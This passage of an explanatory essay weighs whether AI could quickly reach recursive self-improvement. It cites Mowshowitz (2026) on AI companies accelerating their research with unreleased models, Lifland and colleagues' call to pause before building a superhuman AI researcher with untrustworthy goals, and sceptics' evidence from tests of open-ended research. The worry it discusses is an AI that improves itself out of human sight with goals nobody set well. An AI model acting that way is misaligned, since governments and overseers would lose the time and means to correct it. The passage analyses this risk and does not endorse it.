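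Believers have a good reply, which is that AI has often closed a gap in its abilities shortly after sceptics pointed to it. Todd, for instance, had expected producing new mathematical insights to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, but within about a year it was doing both. The reply is weaker against Kapoor and colleagues, because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody can check in the same way whether a research question was worth asking.

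Believers can also answer that recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop in which AI builds better AI, does not have to wait for hospitals or parliaments. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, long before the public sees it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much easier to see when its unreleased models are included. He also says that people inside the companies had long warned of this, and asks why so many outsiders were surprised.

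If he is right, slow institutions would delay new medicines without delaying superintelligence, and governments would have less time to respond than people would expect from the calm economy. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause, or at least slow down, before they build a superhuman AI researcher, because they don't think anyone is on track to give it good goals.

But Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence against bottlenecks is. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test of open-ended research regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers from these tests, the sceptics will lose some of their best evidence against a fast loop, though a clinical trial would still take years.
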